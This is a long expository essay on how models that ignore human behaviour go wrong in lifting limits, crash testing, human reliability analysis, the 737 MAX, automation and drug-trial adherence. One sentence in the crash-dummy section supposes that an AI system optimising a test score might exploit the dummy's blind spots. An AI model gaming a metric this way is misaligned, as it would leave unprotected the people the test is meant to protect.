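Safety engineers have a similar formula for lifting. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) revised it in 1991, and Thomas Waters, Vern Putz-Anderson and colleagues explained the revision in a 1993 paper. The formula multiplies 23 kg, the most that NIOSH recommends anyone lift in ideal conditions, by six factors. Each factor is 1 when conditions are ideal and smaller when they are worse.

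Suppose a warehouse worker lifts a 15 kg box from a low shelf to a conveyor belt once a minute for a full shift. The worker's hands start 30 cm above the floor and 40 cm in front of the ankles, rise 75 cm, and turn 30° to one side. The box has a passable grip.

| Factor | Formula | Value for this lift |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal distance H from ankles to hands (cm) | 25 / H | 0.625 |
| Starting height V of the hands (cm) | 1 − 0.003 × \|V − 75\| | 0.865 |
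| Vertical distance D the load travels (cm) | 0.82 + 4.5 / D | 0.880 |
| Angle of twist A (degrees) | 1 − 0.0032 × A | 0.904 |
| Frequency and duration | from a table | 0.75 |
| Quality of grip | from a table | 0.95 |

The product of the six factors is 0.306, so the recommended limit is 23 × 0.306 = 7.0 kg. The box weighs 2.1 times that, and NIOSH considers any ratio above 1 a sign of increased risk of back pain for at least some workers. If the employer rearranged the shelf so that the worker could hold the box 25 cm from the ankles, the limit would rise to 11.3 kg.

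A human-blind model could have predicted the form of the factor 25/H, which keeps the weight times the distance constant, as on a lever. But the constants depend on the human body. The 25 is roughly how close, in centimetres, a person can hold a box before the stomach gets in the way, and the 75 in the second factor is the knuckle height of a standing worker about 165 cm tall. Calculating mechanical work would not help find the limit, because raising 15 kg by 75 cm takes about 110 joules however far from the body the worker holds it.

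The 23 kg has even less to do with the box. NIOSH combined three criteria, each suited to a different kind of strain:

- The biomechanical criterion limits the force that squeezes the lowest disc of the spine to 3.4 kilonewtons, about the weight of 350 kg. It matters most for heavy lifts that a worker makes only occasionally.
- The physiological criterion limits the energy a worker burns to between 2.2 and 4.7 kilocalories a minute, depending on the height of the lift and how long the work lasts. It matters most for light loads that a worker lifts many times an hour.
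- The psychophysical criterion is what workers themselves find acceptable. In the experiments behind it, volunteers added or removed weight until they felt they could keep lifting the box without straining themselves. NIOSH aimed for loads that 75% of women and about 99% of men would accept.

Researchers found the last of these by asking people to judge for themselves, so nobody could derive it from anatomy. Backs can be injured at loads below the spinal limit, even though that limit looks more objective. In one collection of cadaver tests, spinal segments failed at an average of 4.4 kilonewtons, with a standard deviation of 1.88. If strengths follow a normal distribution, about 30% of segments would fail below NIOSH's limit.

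The constant is also valid only in the formula it was set for. The 1981 version used 40 kg, but for a load 15 cm from the ankles. At 25 cm, the old formula would have allowed 40 × 15/25 = 24 kg, only one kilogram more than the new one. A model that combined the 40 from one document with the 25/H from the other would recommend loads 74% too heavy.

### Almost nobody is average

Choosing a percentile is harder when a design depends on several body measurements at once. One shortcut is to design for a person who is average in all of them. In 1952 Gilbert Daniels, a researcher at a US Air Force laboratory, tested whether such people exist.

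Daniels picked ten body measurements that mattered for clothing from data on 4,063 airmen. A man counted as average on a measurement if he was in roughly the middle 30%. Of the whole group, 1,055 were of average height. Only 302 of these also had an average chest, and 143 of those also had an average sleeve length. The number of men still average on every measurement fell to 28 after five measurements, three after eight and none after ten.

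Simple probability explains most of this. If 30% of men are near the average on each of ten measurements and the measurements are unrelated, the share near the average on all ten is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Real measurements are related, since tall men tend to have long arms, but this only slowed the decline. Daniels still had 28 men after five steps, where unrelated measurements would have left about ten.

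Percentile limits have the same problem. A cockpit that accommodates the middle 90% of pilots on each of ten unrelated measurements would fit only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of them on all ten. If the measurements were related, the figure would be higher but still well short of 90%. This is one reason cockpits and cars have adjustable seats.

A human-blind model could have found this result by counting rows in Daniels's full table, but not from a table of averages, because averages do not show how measurements vary together. The model would also have to account for the fact that one pilot has to fit the whole cockpit at once. This is a simple fact about people, but a system that optimised the seat, pedals and controls separately could miss it.

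### The wrong body in the driver's seat

Even a complete set of body measurements misleads engineers if it doesn't represent the people who will use the design. For decades, regulators have tested frontal crash protection in cars mainly with a dummy that represents a mid-sized American man, about 175 cm tall and 78 kg. The usual female dummy is largely a scaled-down version of it, about 150 cm tall and 49 kg, and represents only the smallest women.

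Jason Forman and colleagues at the University of Virginia reported in 2019 that women wearing seat belts had 73% higher odds of serious injury in frontal crashes than belted men, after allowing for crash severity, the car's age, and the occupant's age, height and build. The crash-test dummy may not be the only cause. In 2021 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found that much of the difference came from the kinds of cars women drive and the kinds of crashes they have. In similar crashes, the gap in serious injuries was much smaller, though women still suffered more leg injuries.

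The gap between women's and men's risk is also smaller in newer cars. A 2022 analysis by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimated that a woman's risk of dying in a comparable crash was 18.3% higher than a man's in cars of model years 1960 to 2009, and 6.3% higher in those from 2010 to 2020. For cars from 2015 on, the estimate was 2.9%, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Better belts and airbags therefore seem to have helped women even while the tests relied on the older dummies. In November 2025 the US Department of Transportation unveiled a more advanced female dummy, designed from data on women's bodies rather than scaled down from a man's.

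When an engineer improves a car's crash-test score with the male dummy, the score gives correct feedback about that dummy but doesn't show how a woman's neck or legs would fare. An AI system that optimised the same score would lack the same information, and might exploit that gap more thoroughly.

### Missing numbers and misapplied ones

A human-blind model might therefore omit a constant, as when it sets t to zero. That error is large but consistent, and setting t to 2.5 corrects it. The model might instead include the constant but use it where it no longer applies. Its answers would then be right on ordinary roads but wrong on unusual ones, and the arithmetic would look the same in both cases.

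The 2.5-second reaction time is easy to misapply. The National Academies warn against treating reaction time as a fixed human attribute. Their handbook gives 1.6 seconds for an obstacle in plain view, but 5 seconds or more when visibility is poor. At 60 mph, a driver who takes 5 seconds to react travels 441 ft before braking and another 345.5 ft while braking, or about 787 ft in total. The Green Book limits the standard distance to "reasonably competent and alert drivers" in ordinary circumstances. For a driver who has to make sense of a confusing city junction before stopping, it allows 9.1 seconds, for a distance of 1,150 ft at 60 mph.

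A simple correction for age, such as a model adding a second to t for everyone over 65, may not work. The handbook lists several things that slow older drivers, including glare, low contrast, visual clutter and stiffer movement, and adds that they brake less hard. But in a test-track experiment that Savolainen and colleagues cite, 15 older drivers reacted to an unexpected object in 1.06 seconds on average, and 49 young ones in 1.10. The sample was small, and the test may not have involved the conditions that trouble older people most. If so, age matters a lot on an unlit road at night but not much on a clear day, and no single correction would be right for both.

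NIOSH did not intend its lifting equation for lifting with one hand, lifting while seated or kneeling, or lifting people. A hospital could enter a patient's weight and get an answer to the nearest tenth of a kilogram, but the equation does not account for the fact that a patient may grab the nurse or go limp halfway through the lift.

For automated cars, the standard constants may instead be too cautious. *Autonomous Vehicles and Vertical Road Design* (2026) recalculates the curves for a road with no human drivers, using reaction times of 0.2 and 0.5 seconds and sensors 1.6 to 2 metres above the ground. The resulting crest curves are 47 to 63% shorter than under the Greek standard. The calculation leaves out fog, dirt on the sensors and other real conditions, and nobody has tested it against data from actual roads. Even if the results held up, they would not justify shorter curves while automated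 cars share the road with human drivers.

Road designers would still need some human figures even if no one drove. A car presses its passengers into their seats at the bottom of a dip, and the Green Book considers this comfortable up to an acceleration of about 1 ft/s². A 60 mph road that goes from 4% downhill to 4% uphill needs a curve about 620 ft long to stay within that limit.

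## Operator error in safety analysis

Reaction times and lifting limits describe people who are doing what the designer expects, but safety engineers also have to plan for people who don't. People can cause failures by leaving a valve shut or pressing the wrong key, but they are also the last safeguard, because they may notice that a machine has gone wrong and correct it. A human-blind model would make a system look safer than it is if it left out people's mistakes, and more dangerous if it left out their rescues. If it accounted for operators being supposed to step in but not for how often they fail to, it would overestimate the protection they provide.

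### A valve left closed

Engineers often do this kind of analysis with a fault tree. They start from the failure they want to avoid and work down through the events that could cause it, joining the events with gates. An OR gate means that any one of the events is enough to cause the failure, while an AND gate means that they all have to happen. If two independent events have probabilities p and q, an AND gate gives p × q, and an OR gate gives 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), which is close to p + q when both are small.

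In an invented example, a pump that cools a chemical tank in an emergency has a hardware failure once in 10,000 demands. After maintenance, technicians leave its outlet valve closed 3 times in 1,000. Either event stops the water, so the chance of failure is about 0.0001 + 0.003 = 0.0031, or 31 times the chance of hardware failure alone. A human-blind model could predict that a closed valve would block the flow, but would have no basis for predicting that anyone would leave it closed. It might recommend a pump with half the hardware failure rate, which would cut the true risk by less than 2%.

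Now suppose that an alarm sounds when the flow is low, and that an operator finds and opens a closed valve in time nine times out of ten. The cooling then fails if the pump breaks, or if the valve is closed and the operator doesn't open it in time, so the probability of failure is 0.0001 + 0.003 × 0.1 = 0.0004. An analyst who left out the operator's response would overestimate the risk almost eightfold. An analyst who assumed that the operator always succeeds would get 0.0001, the same as for a plant with no people in it.

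### Putting a number on a mistake

The 0.003 and the 0.1 are human error probabilities, the estimated chances that a person fails at a defined task on one occasion. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long estimated these probabilities with SPAR-H, a method that David Gertman, Harold Blackman and colleagues published in 2005. SPAR-H uses base rates of 0.01 for diagnosis (working out what is wrong and what to do about it) and 0.001 for carrying out an action.

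The analyst multiplies the base rate by eight performance shaping factors: time available, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty and work processes. Each factor is 1 in ordinary conditions. A technician's inexperience multiplies the base rate for actions by 3, from 0.001 to the 0.003 in the valve example. Barely adequate time multiplies the base rate for diagnosis by 10, from 0.01 to the operator's 0.1.

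Several bad conditions together can push the product above 1, which is impossible for a probability. Suppose the operator is under high stress (a factor of 2), the fault is highly complex (5) and the gauges are misleading (50). The factors multiply to 500, and 0.01 × 500 = 5. When three or more factors are adverse, SPAR-H therefore replaces simple multiplication with

P = N × F / [N × (F − 1) + 1],

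where N is the base rate and F is the product of the factors. In this case P = 5 / 5.99, or 0.83. An operator who would have saved the tank nine times in ten now saves it about once in six, and the chance that the cooling fails rises from 0.0004 to 0.0026.

A human-blind model could do this calculation, but someone would have to supply the judgment that the gauges were misleading. A gauge is misleading if the people who read it reach the wrong conclusion, so rating it requires some idea of what they will conclude.

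### Mistakes that come together

Safety engineers like to add a second check, but its benefit depends on whether the two checks fail for the same reasons. The standard way to estimate the benefit comes from THERP, a method Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the NRC. THERP starts with k, the chance that the second check fails on its own, and raises it according to how closely the checks are linked. The table shows the results for two checks that each fail 1% of the time.

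| Dependence | Chance that the second check fails if the first has failed | Value for k = 0.01 | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.010 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.060 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.151 | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.505 | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 |

Under high dependence, replacing the second checker with one who is ten times as careful would lower the chance of a double failure by only about 1%. Having a different person do the check on a different day would help far more.

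The same formulas apply to backup equipment. If the owner of the chemical tank installs a second, identical pump and the hardware failures are independent, both pumps break once in 100 million demands. But if the same technician services both valves on the same shift, with high dependence between the two jobs, both valves are closed with probability 0.003 × 0.5015, or about once in 670 demands. The hardware-only estimate is therefore too low by a factor of 150,000. Analysts also allow for faults that affect both pumps, but even if one hardware failure in ten did so, an estimate that ignores human error would still be 150 times too low.

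When the accident at Three Mile Island began in 1979, the valves in both emergency feedwater lines were closed, and operators took eight minutes to notice. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that the delay made little difference to the outcome but added to the confusion.

The percentages in the formulas (5% for low dependence, 14.3% for moderate and 50% for high) never had a documented technical basis, according to Yang and Park (2026) in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. Swain and Guttmann recommended revising them when data became available, but Yang and Park note that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades.

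Yang and Park made a first attempt to measure dependence, using students who operated a simplified reactor simulator. In one case, five of 15 students failed an action, and one of those five also failed a later action. With an assumed base rate of 0.001 for the later action, the degree of dependence is (0.2 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.001), or about 20%. Their eight examples range from 20% to 100%. Each value is based on one or two double failures, so it is very uncertain. The examples do not include any pair of actions that never failed together.

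EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, has tried a different approach. Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026) explain in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* that the older method can produce tens of thousands of combinations of errors to evaluate. With EPRI's method, analysts look for a single misunderstanding that could defeat several actions, and add it to the fault tree under an OR gate with each of them. They must also write a "narrative" of how the crew would come to share the misunderstanding. A human-blind model could put the misunderstanding in the right place on the tree but would struggle to write the narrative.

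### Predictions and real crews

Researchers have tested methods of human reliability analysis (HRA) by asking analysts to predict how real crews would perform. *The International HRA Empirical Study*, published by the NRC, describes the largest such test. Fourteen licensed crews each handled four simulated emergencies at a research centre in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts estimated the chance that a crew would fail at each important action, and the people who evaluated their predictions did not see the crews' results until afterwards.

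In one emergency, a tube broke in a steam generator, and the crew had to identify the damaged generator and isolate it. In the ordinary version, all 14 crews succeeded according to the NRC, although *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016), a later paper on the same experiment, lists one failure. A harder version used the same crews and task, and differed mainly in the information on the control panel. The instruments that would normally have detected radiation from the leak had failed, and seven of the 14 crews did not complete the task as required.

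In another emergency, the steam generators lost their water supply. The crews were supposed to start a backup cooling method called bleed and feed when the level fell below 12% in two of the three generators. In the harder version, two gauges stuck just above 12% while the real level fell to zero. Seven of the ten crews in the analysis did not start bleed and feed before the generators ran dry. Some of them followed the written criterion literally even though the gauge readings no longer made sense.

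All seven crews then started it before the reactor core would have been damaged. Most of the analysts had used THERP's dependence formulas, which treat a crew that has failed once as more likely to fail again. But the crews were still watching the plant and getting new information as conditions changed, so their failure probabilities should have gone down.

The predictions had other problems:

- Even without the highest and lowest estimates, the teams' figures for the same action differed by a factor of roughly 30 to 100 in the broken-tube emergencies and about 10 in the others.
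- Many teams' estimates were too low for the actions that crews found hardest.
- Some analysts correctly identified what would make an action difficult but did not raise their numbers to match.
- No method was consistently too cautious or too optimistic, so a user couldn't correct for its bias.

A smaller study with four American crews gave similar results. All four crews failed the hardest action and three failed the next hardest, and the analysts had again tended to underestimate how difficult both were. Different teams of analysts got somewhat less consistent results with SPAR-H than with three other methods.

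The experimenters made several emergencies unusually difficult and set stricter deadlines than a normal plant analysis would. Fourteen crews are also too few to check small probabilities. Even if none of them fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 19%, because at that rate all 14 would still succeed about 5% of the time (0.81¹⁴). The studies are therefore good evidence about difficult actions but provide little evidence on whether a routine error happens once in 1,000 attempts or once in 10,000.

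The NRC has since been moving from SPAR-H to IDHEAS-ECA, a newer method it developed partly because analysts had begun to study situations that the existing methods were not designed for. The new method separates the chance that a crew runs out of time from the chance that the crew fails to detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do, carry out the decision or coordinate with others. Under its procedure for dependence between errors, analysts consider how the first failure changes the conditions for the next action instead of adding a fixed percentage. Smith (2025), in *Research Information Letter (RIL) 2024-17*, told NRC managers that staff had used the method to reassess several of the most important human errors in the agency's plant models and had recommended improvements to it.

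### How Boeing classified a failure

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when a safety analysis depends on people responding correctly. The National Transportation Safety Board took part in both investigations, and its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing had assessed the system involved.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS that tilted part of the tail to push the nose back down. It activated when a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS moved the tail again five seconds later.

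Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), its engineers assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. They also assumed that pilots would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls and follow a memorised procedure. Under these assumptions, the failure would increase the crew's workload or somewhat reduce their control over the aircraft, so Boeing classified it as a "major" hazard, below the two more serious classes, "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

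The class determined how safe the system had to be. Under the usual rules, a major failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a catastrophic one may happen only once in a billion and must never result from a single fault. The "major" classification allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor at a time, which a "catastrophic" classification would have prohibited.

Boeing checked its assumptions with pilots in a simulator. The simulator moved the tail as MCAS would, and the pilots could see the trim wheel turning beside them, feel the controls getting heavier and watch the nose drop. But the tests did not include the sensor fault that might trigger MCAS. That fault would also make the captain's control column shake, as it does in a stall warning, and bring up alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings differed.

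Three crews faced the combination in actual flight. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the crew countered several nose-down movements before the captain cut the power to the tail's electric motor. The captain switched the power back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off again. The crew adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

On the next flight of the same aircraft, a different crew countered the movement more than 20 times in six minutes without cutting the power. They did not fully counter the last few movements, and the crash killed all 189 people on board.

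On an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the crew cut the power, but the tail was already pushing the nose down and they had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before the crash, the power seems to have been on again. MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA had issued an emergency instruction to use the cut-off switches after the first crash, so knowing about the switches was not enough.

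The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently from one another, and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. It recommended that the FAA make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and develop tested methods for checking what pilots will do. It also noted that a 2002 study by the FAA and industry had found that no method existed for estimating the chance of human error with a particular design.

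A human-blind model could have avoided part of Boeing's mistake. It could have traced which alerts one faulty sensor sets off without any information about pilots, because the wiring and software determine them. It could not have predicted how a shaking control column and several conflicting warnings would affect a pilot trying to identify the main problem. Boeing's engineers weren't human-blind, and they even had some evidence against their assumption. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic.

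Boeing's redesign depends less on the pilots. MCAS now compares two sensors, activates only once each time their readings show too steep an angle, and cannot move the tail further than a pilot can counteract by pulling on the controls. A human-blind model could have suggested all three changes if someone had instructed it not to assume that pilots would respond quickly.

### Tubes that fit the wrong port

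Designers can sometimes make a mistake physically impossible. For decades, hospitals used the same conical connector, the Luer, on intravenous lines, feeding tubes, blood pressure cuffs and many other devices. A nurse could therefore connect a supply of liquid food to a patient's vein. In 2006 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, described nine cases of misconnected tubes that had killed eight patients and permanently injured the ninth. A 2011 review by Debora Simmons and colleagues collected 116 cases involving feeding tubes, 21 of them fatal.

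If a group of hospitals makes ten million connections a year and staff get one in a million wrong, there are ten misconnections a year. Training that halved the error rate would leave five, and a new employee or a badly lit room could raise the rate again.

Engineers developed an international standard under which tubes for different uses have connectors of different shapes. The feeding tube connector, ENFit, does not fit a Luer port, so a nurse who picks up the wrong tube can't attach it. The FDA urged hospitals to switch to such connectors in 2018.

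A human-blind model is well suited to preventing tubing misconnections, because the analysis doesn't depend on how often nurses pick up the wrong tube. The model could list every pair of ports that fit together, work out what would happen if fluid flowed between them, and change the shapes wherever the result would be dangerous. With six kinds of tube that share one connector, there are only 15 pairs to check. The analysis might still leave out what people do when a connector won't fit. Hospitals used adapters while they changed over to ENFit feeding-tube connectors, and an adapter can make a dangerous connection possible again.

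### Whether "human error" explains anything

Some safety researchers think that counting human errors is the wrong approach. Sidney Dekker, a former airline pilot, argues that people usually do what makes sense to them at the time, and that "human error" is a label investigators apply once they know the outcome. According to the preliminary accident report, the Ethiopian first officer tried to adjust the tail by hand and said that it was not working. The crew then apparently restored power to the electric motor, and MCAS activated again. That outcome makes the decision look like a mistake, but to a crew struggling to hold the nose up, trying the motor again may have seemed the only option left.

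Erik Hollnagel, another critic, had earlier developed CREAM, a human reliability method that one of the teams used in the Halden study. He came to argue that people constantly trade thoroughness for efficiency, and that the shortcuts that occasionally cause accidents are usually how the work gets done. An analyst who records only the failures would therefore misunderstand the behaviour.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objects that fault trees stop too early. In Leveson's view, an accident happens when a whole system, including its managers and regulators, loses control of a hazard. An analyst who took this view of the MAX case would trace it back from the pilots to Boeing's wish to sell an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without new simulator training. Leveson also argues that organisations adapt to pressure and drift towards greater risk, so an error rate measured today may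 be wrong next year.

The valve example shows how adaptation could defeat a safety measure. The owner of the plant learns that technicians leave the valve closed 3 times in 1,000 and hires an inspector who catches 90% of these errors. The fault tree now gives a rate of 0.3 uncaught errors in 1,000. But the technicians know that someone will check their work, so they hurry and leave the valve closed 10 times in 1,000. The inspector rarely finds anything, gets careless and catches only 60% of the errors. The valve is now left closed 4 times in 1,000, more often than before the inspector was hired.

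George Apostolakis, a risk analyst who later served as an NRC commissioner, defended quantified analysis in a 2004 essay. He admitted that it handles errors during accidents and the effects of an organisation's culture poorly, but pointed out that regulators do not decide from the numbers alone and that the analysis often reveals dangerous sequences of events that engineers had overlooked. The first large study of this kind, which the NRC published in 1975, identified small leaks and operator errors as important sources of risk, and the two occurred together at Three Mile Island four years later.

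Practitioners can also reply that a closed valve blocks the water whether or not "error" fairly describes what the technician did. Leaving human error out of a fault tree sets its probability to zero, and a rough estimate of 3 in 1,000 is much closer to the truth.

Both sides could cite the Halden results. The analysts mostly gave higher probabilities to the hardest actions than to the easy ones, which is useful for deciding what to fix. But they disagreed far too much for anyone to trust a small difference between two designs, and the crews' behaviour depended on details that a base rate leaves out. Adaptation is a particularly serious problem for a human-blind model, because a table of error rates would not show that the model's own recommendations could change those rates.

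### The work that automation leaves behind

In a short 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial operators, explained the problems with automating as much as possible to avoid human error. Designers who want to eliminate the operator leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest. Designers can also make mistakes, which the operator then has to deal with.

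Automation also makes those remaining tasks harder. Operators lose skills they rarely use, and they know less about the current state of a process they have not been controlling. Bainbridge also cited research showing that after about half an hour, people can no longer watch effectively for rare events. So an operator who is out of practice must take over suddenly, usually when something rare has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which hardly ever need human help, may require the greatest investment in training.

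Suppose that a process goes wrong 100 times a year and operators who run it by hand fix the problem 99% of the time, so there is one accident a year. The owner then installs an automatic controller that handles 95 of the 100 problems. An analyst who assumed that the operators would still fix 99% of the rest would predict one accident in 20 years. But if the operators are now out of practice and fix only 80%, one of the five remaining problems becomes an accident each year, and the plant is no safer than before.

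The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 followed this pattern. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed probes, and the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic at night. According to the French investigators, the two co-pilots had never practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The NTSB cites the accident in its 737 MAX report because the successive failure messages did not help the crew identify the blocked probes or find the right procedure. The aircraft stalled and fell into the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

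## Patient and clinician behaviour in medical problems

Doctors have to rely on patients at nearly every step between a drug's action in the body and its effect on a population. Unlike the people airlines and power plants depend on for safety, most patients have no training.

Suppose a drug cures 90% of the people who take it as directed. A person with the disease first has to mention the symptoms to a doctor. The doctor has to recognise them and prescribe the drug, and the patient has to start taking it and not stop too early. If each of these five steps goes right 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 0.8⁵ = 33% of people with the disease complete the treatment, and about 29% are cured. Raising the drug's cure rate from 90% to 95% would increase that 29% by less than 2 percentage points, while improving any one of the steps from 80% to 90% would increase it by nearly 4.

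The 90% is the drug's efficacy, or how well it works when people use it as intended. Its effectiveness is how well it works as people actually use it. A human-blind model could in principle predict efficacy from chemistry and physiology, but effectiveness also depends on adherence, the extent to which patients take a treatment as prescribed.

Both figures are well known for contraceptives. The table gives standard American estimates, compiled by James Trussell and colleagues, of the percentage of women who become pregnant in their first year of using each method.

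| Method | Perfect use | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive pill | 0.3% | 7% |
| Injection every three months | 0.2% | 4% |
| Male condom | 2% | 13% |
| Copper IUD (coil) | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Implant | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The pill fails half as often as the copper IUD with perfect use, but almost nine times as often with typical use. The IUD does better in typical use because it works whether or not anyone remembers it. A model that ignored human behaviour and ranked methods by perfect use would recommend the pill over the IUD, which would usually be bad advice for a woman who mainly wanted to avoid pregnancy. Forgotten pills may not explain the whole gap, since the women who choose each method differ in age and other ways.

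### How missed doses dilute a result

Poor adherence also makes drugs look weaker in trials. Let e be the proportion of infections that a drug prevents in people who take it, and a the proportion of participants who take it. If the others get no benefit, then

observed effect ≈ a × e.

A drug that prevents 90% of infections will seem to prevent only 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% if 30% of participants take it.

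A smaller effect is also much harder to detect. The chance variation in a trial's result shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so detecting an effect a third as large takes about nine times as many people. The number needed grows as 1/a², where a is the adherence rate, so a trial with 30% adherence must be about 11 times as large as one with full adherence. This approximation understates the increase for a drug this strong.

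The calculation treats each participant as taking either every dose or none, although many people take only some. It also assumes that the drug does not change people's other behaviour, and that takers and non-takers would have had the same risk without it. If instead the 30% who take the drug would have had half the others' risk anyway, they would account for only 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.7) = 18% of the infections in an untreated group, and the observed effect would fall from 27% to 16%.

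### Two HIV trials with little drug in the blood

Poor adherence undermined two large trials of pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), in which people without HIV take antiviral drugs to avoid catching it. In the FEM-PrEP trial, reported in *Preexposure Prophylaxis for HIV Infection among African Women* (2012), Van Damme, Corneli and colleagues gave 2,120 women in Kenya, South Africa and Tanzania a placebo or a daily pill containing tenofovir and emtricitabine. They stopped the trial early because the pill did not seem to work. In the main analysis, 33 women on the drug caught HIV, compared with 35 on the placebo.

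At the end, 95% of the women said they had usually or always taken their pills, and counts of returned pills suggested they had taken them on 88% of days. Blood tests indicated lower use than either figure. Among women in the drug group who had not caught HIV, fewer than 40% had enough tenofovir in their blood to show that they had taken a pill in the previous two days.

An analyst who believed the pill counts would have wrongly concluded that the drug did not work in women. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed the pill would cut infections by 70%. If that was its effect in women who took it, 88% adherence should have produced a reduction of about 62%, but the trial's 95% confidence interval ruled out anything above 41%. At 37% adherence, which is closer to what the blood tests showed, the expected reduction is only 26%. By a standard formula, a trial needs about 460 infections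 for a 90% chance of detecting a reduction that small, but FEM-PrEP had only 68.

*Tenofovir-Based Preexposure Prophylaxis for HIV Infection among African Women* (Marrazzo, Ramjee and colleagues, 2015) reports the results of VOICE, a trial of two kinds of daily pill and a vaginal gel in 5,029 women in South Africa, Uganda and Zimbabwe. None of the three products significantly reduced HIV infections. Adherence was estimated at 90% from interviews and 86% from counts of returned products. But the researchers found tenofovir in only 25 to 30% of blood samples, and at least half of the women they tested in each drug group had none in any of their quarterly samples.

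The same drugs had worked in Partners PrEP, a trial in couples where one partner had HIV and the other knew it. *Model-based predictions of protective HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis adherence levels in cisgender women* gives the share of blood samples without detectable tenofovir in each trial, which allows a rough test of the dilution formula. If 81% adherence produced the 66% reduction among women in Partners PrEP, the reduction among women who took the pill was about 0.66 / 0.81, or 81%.

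| Trial of the combined pill | Samples with tenofovir | Predicted change in infections | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners PrEP (women) | 81% | (used to set the formula) | 66% fewer |
| FEM-PrEP | 36% | 29% fewer | 6% fewer |
| VOICE | 29% | 24% fewer | 4% more |

Both failed trials did worse than the formula predicts, although the predictions are within the trials' margins of error (only just, for VOICE). One likely reason is that the women who took their pills were at lower risk of HIV to begin with. In VOICE, women who were married or over 25 were more likely to have tenofovir in their blood and, in the placebo group, less likely to catch HIV. Van Damme and colleagues suspected low adherence but could not rule out biological causes, such as partners with unusually high levels of the virus.

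The women's reasons for not taking the pills were beliefs and worries that no table of drug properties includes. About 70% of those in FEM-PrEP thought they had little or no risk of catching HIV in the coming month, although about 5% a year were catching it. According to *PrEP uptake, persistence, adherence, and effect of retrospective drug level feedback*, women in the two trials also mentioned fear of side effects, their partners' reactions, and doubts about taking a drug that might not work or might be a placebo. Those doubts would be weaker outside a trial, so adherence measured in a trial may not predict adherence in ordinary use.

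The same person can also take a drug one month and not the next. In *Facilitators of Adherence to the Study Pill in the FEM-PrEP Clinical Trial*, 23% of a sample of 150 women rarely or never took the pill, and 60% had drug levels that fluctuated over time.

Many of the women in FEM-PrEP struggled with a second daily pill too. Those who chose oral contraceptives had 29 pregnancies per 100 woman-years, about four times the typical American rate. Most had apparently started them to join the trial, which required an effective contraceptive. Only 176 women were using them when they applied, compared with 638 when they enrolled.

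A human-blind model could have designed the blood test for tenofovir, but it would have had little reason to propose it, because a count of returned pills appears to measure how many pills people swallowed. To see the need for the test, someone had to suspect that women might throw pills away before a visit.

### Patients who took their placebo

When many women in a trial do not take the drug, as in VOICE, an obvious response is to compare those who took it with those who did not. In the gel group, women with tenofovir in their blood at the first quarterly visit caught HIV at a rate of 1.9 per 100 woman-years, compared with 6.1 for the rest, which looks like strong protection.

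The Coronary Drug Project, an American trial of heart drugs that began in the 1960s, showed that comparing patients who take their medicine with those who do not can mislead. In results published in 1980, 20.0% of the men on clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug, died within five years, compared with 20.9% of those on placebo, so the drug made almost no difference to deaths. Within the clofibrate group, 15.0% of the men who took at least 80% of their medicine died, compared with 24.6% of those who took less. That difference alone would suggest that clofibrate cut deaths by 39%, but the placebo group had a similar difference, with deaths among 15.1% of the men who took their capsules faithfully and about 28% of those who did not.

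An inert capsule is unlikely to have halved the death rate. The men who kept taking it were probably healthier, or more likely to follow their doctors' other advice, and some who stopped may have done so because they were getting worse. The project's researchers adjusted for 40 characteristics recorded at the start, but a gap of more than 9 percentage points remained. In 2016 Eleanor Murray and Miguel Hernán reanalysed the placebo group with newer methods that also adjusted for changes in the men's health during the trial. The gap fell to about 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

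Missed doses differ from random losses. If a freezer fails and destroys a tenth of a laboratory's samples, a chemist can analyse the rest and get the same answer with slightly less precision. But if an analyst discards the patients who skipped their pills, the remaining patients are healthier than average, so the analysis overstates the drug's benefit.

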